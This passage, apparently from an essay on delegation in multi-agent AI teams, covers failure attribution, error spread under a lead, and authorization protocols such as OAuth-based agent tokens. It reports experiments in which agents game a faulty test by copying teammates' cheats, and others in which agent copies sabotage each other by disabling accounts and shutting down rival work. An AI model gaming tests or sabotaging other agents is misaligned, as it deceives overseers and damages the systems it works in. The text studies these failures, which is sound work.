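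The hand-built system is harder partly because its records average about 52 steps, compared with 9 for the generated ones. Delegation itself also seems to make the problem harder. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out single-agent records because models already find nearly all the mistakes in them.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) looks for the step that went wrong by working backwards from the final result through the records of who passed what to whom. It then shows a model mainly the steps it reaches this way. In the main tests, it found the exact step about two to three percentage points more often than the best of ten earlier methods, while processing 66–90% fewer tokens. A record of who delegated to whom, which the repaired supervising duty needs for returning a task, therefore also helps to find out what went wrong.

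These scores depend on what counts as the decisive mistake. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest mistake whose correction would turn failure into success, and assume that every later action is then correct too. Suppose Mara misspells the customer's name in the specification on Monday, which does no harm, and on Tuesday Jonas writes code that crashes. If we correct the spelling and everything after it, the module works. Under a literal reading of the definition, Mara's misspelling is therefore the decisive mistake.

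Liao and colleagues instead let the work continue from the corrected step as it otherwise would. Jonas's code still crashes when the spelling is right, so he is blamed. Suppose, however, that Mara forgets a feature the customer needs and Jonas's code also crashes. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves the customer without a usable module, so neither mistake is decisive. This is a responsibility gap like the ones in the logics of blame, even though both Mara and Jonas did something wrong.

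Test data can hide this problem, as when *CoEvo-RSI* keeps only records with a single error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rejects the assumption that each failure has one right explanation. It finds that models do well when their answers are sampled repeatedly and scored against several human perspectives. A developer repairing the team can use several explanations, since both Mara's specification and Jonas's code need work. A company deciding who pays for the damage still needs a rule for choosing among them.

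### Does a lead stop mistakes from spreading?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They gave every arrangement the same tools and overall reasoning budget.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Error amplification in the records |
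|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Workers with no contact, whose results are simply joined | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Workers under a lead | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Workers who debate as equals | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Workers under a lead who also talk to each other | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks fail, so it doesn't show that a lead prevents three quarters of the errors that spread among independent workers. Independent workers failed at 63.0% of tasks, only 1.18 times the single agent's rate of 53.4%. With a lead, the failure rate was 1.01 times the single agent's. Error amplification also had no significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues took other features of the teams into account, but that test is rather weak because they used the same five amplification values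 for all six sets of tasks.

On average, then, adding a lead undid the harm of splitting up the work without checking it, but teams with a lead did no better than a single agent. Results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, teams with a lead solved 63.1% of tasks and single agents 34.9%, because different workers could study filings, news and business operations separately. In a planning task from the game Minecraft, replacing a single agent with a team and a lead reduced the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object. The lead instead assigned one worker to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although only the crafting needed doing.

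A team's results also seem to depend more on the models that do the work than on the model that assigns it. In one web research test, teams with strong workers and a weak lead did better than teams with a strong lead and weak workers. This held for models from all three companies in the study.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) offers a simple formal model of how a lead limits errors. Suppose n workers do separate parts of a task, each makes an error with probability p, and one surviving error ruins the result. If their errors are independent and the lead catches each with probability d, then

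chance of failure = 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

With four workers and p = 0.1, the team fails 34% of the time if nobody checks the work. If the lead catches three out of four errors, the team fails 9.6% of the time, slightly less than the 10% rate at which one worker fails at one part.

The model can't explain the factor of 17.2, although *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites that figure alongside the theorem. Without a lead, a team of n workers is at most n times as likely to fail as one worker, and Kim and colleagues' main teams had at most four agents, so the model allows a factor of at most four for them. The assumption about the lead is also optimistic when all the agents are copies of one language model. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their code branch, "mvp-game-loop". A lead so similar to its workers may well miss mistakes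 it would have made itself.

### Cheating that survives rejection

Checking has a further limit when workers can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the faulty test. A dishonest one could write a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected, which the instructions forbade. The agents in the following experiments all used the same OpenAI model:

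| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, with a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but rejecting the work did not stop others from copying it. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, 59 (34%) cheated themselves. The comparison with agents working alone, 7% of whom cheated, is only approximate because the experiment had no group that saw a reviewed record without a cheat.

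Vaid suggests that cheats are copied because a mark of acceptance works as permission and because the cheat itself shows a method that passes the test. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but the method stays visible. This matters for any rule that returns a task after a failure. If Mara rejects Jonas's dishonest program and gives the module to Tom with everything Jonas wrote, Tom also receives instructions for cheating. It might be better to pass on only the reason for the rejection. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

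Warnings worked well only if they came early. After an honest teammate sent a message about the faulty test, 20% of agents still cheated when the record did not show whether the cheat had passed, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

The cheating also continued on new problems. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Replacing the worker after a failure may therefore help even if the substitute is a copy of the same model, whereas human organizations usually replace a worker to get someone with different skills.

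The results vary greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat accepted in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. The cheating differs from the secret deals in Tirole's principal–agent model because nobody offered these agents a reward for copying.

### Recording who may do what

Some failures arise because two delegators give orders that cannot both succeed. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language and without knowing about the others. The agents soon began to sabotage each other by disabling accounts and writing programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work. With Mythos 5, the conflict ended in a truce in 98% of the 120 runs, but in most runs with two older models it ended by force or not at all. A logic that assumes exactly one agent controls each fact rules out this situation. In practice, someone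 has to ensure that only one agent has the right to change the program.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a broad framework for making delegation explicit. It treats delegation as a series of decisions about who gets a task, which also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. These decisions should include clear roles and limits, a clear statement of what the delegator wants, and ways for the parties to establish trust. The framework covers people and AI agents in networks where a delegate can delegate further.

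*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for economic transactions by AI agents, lists the framework's nine dimensions of safe delegation, including monitoring, verifying that the task is complete, and rollback (undoing what the delegate has done). Rollback covers a problem that the rules for returning tasks don't. If Jonas deletes half the customer's data while working on the module, putting the module back on Mara's list doesn't restore the data. But the framework is conceptual, and Tomašev and colleagues leave its implementation open. Unlike LAO or JaCaMo, it therefore doesn't let a designer deduce or enforce that a particular agent will act after a failure.

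*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) addresses the narrower problem of showing whose authority an agent acts under. If Jonas's program requests the customer's files, the customer's server must check who sent the program and what it may read. The paper proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites already use to let people log in and share access. A digital token carries information about the agent's human user. Someone with several agents can also set the rules for all of them in one place.

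Long delegation chains cause problems for existing standards. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person is present to consent and that delegation takes only one step. If an agent reuses its user's token, the server can't tell the agent from the user. If Ines's agent passes her token to Mara's agent, which passes it to Jonas's, all three agents' actions look like Ines's own.

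*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes that servers check the whole chain. No delegate may receive more permissions than its delegator has, so in the example:

Jonas's permissions ⊆ Mara's permissions ⊆ Ines's permissions

This keeps a worker from gaining access that nobody above it had. It suits software acting for one user, but human organizations often work differently. A hospital manager who isn't allowed to prescribe drugs can still assign a doctor to treat patients, because the doctor's permission to prescribe comes from a medical licence. The proposal also allows a limit on the length of a delegation chain, which could stop endless handovers.

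| Proposal | Chains | Monitoring | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | people and AI agents can delegate further in a network | part of the framework, together with verifying completed work | rollback, and adapting to unexpected failures |
| *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* | connects an agent to the user it acts for | lets a server see which user is behind a request | shows whom to ask afterwards |
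| *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* | servers check every link | lets a server see who authorized each step | delegators can withdraw permissions |

Tokens grant permission but don't assign duties. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* recommends time limits, so suppose Jonas's permission to use the customer's server expires on day 15. If the module isn't ready by then, he can no longer finish it, but the expired token doesn't oblige Mara to take over. The company would need to arrange for responsibility for the module to return to her when his access ends.
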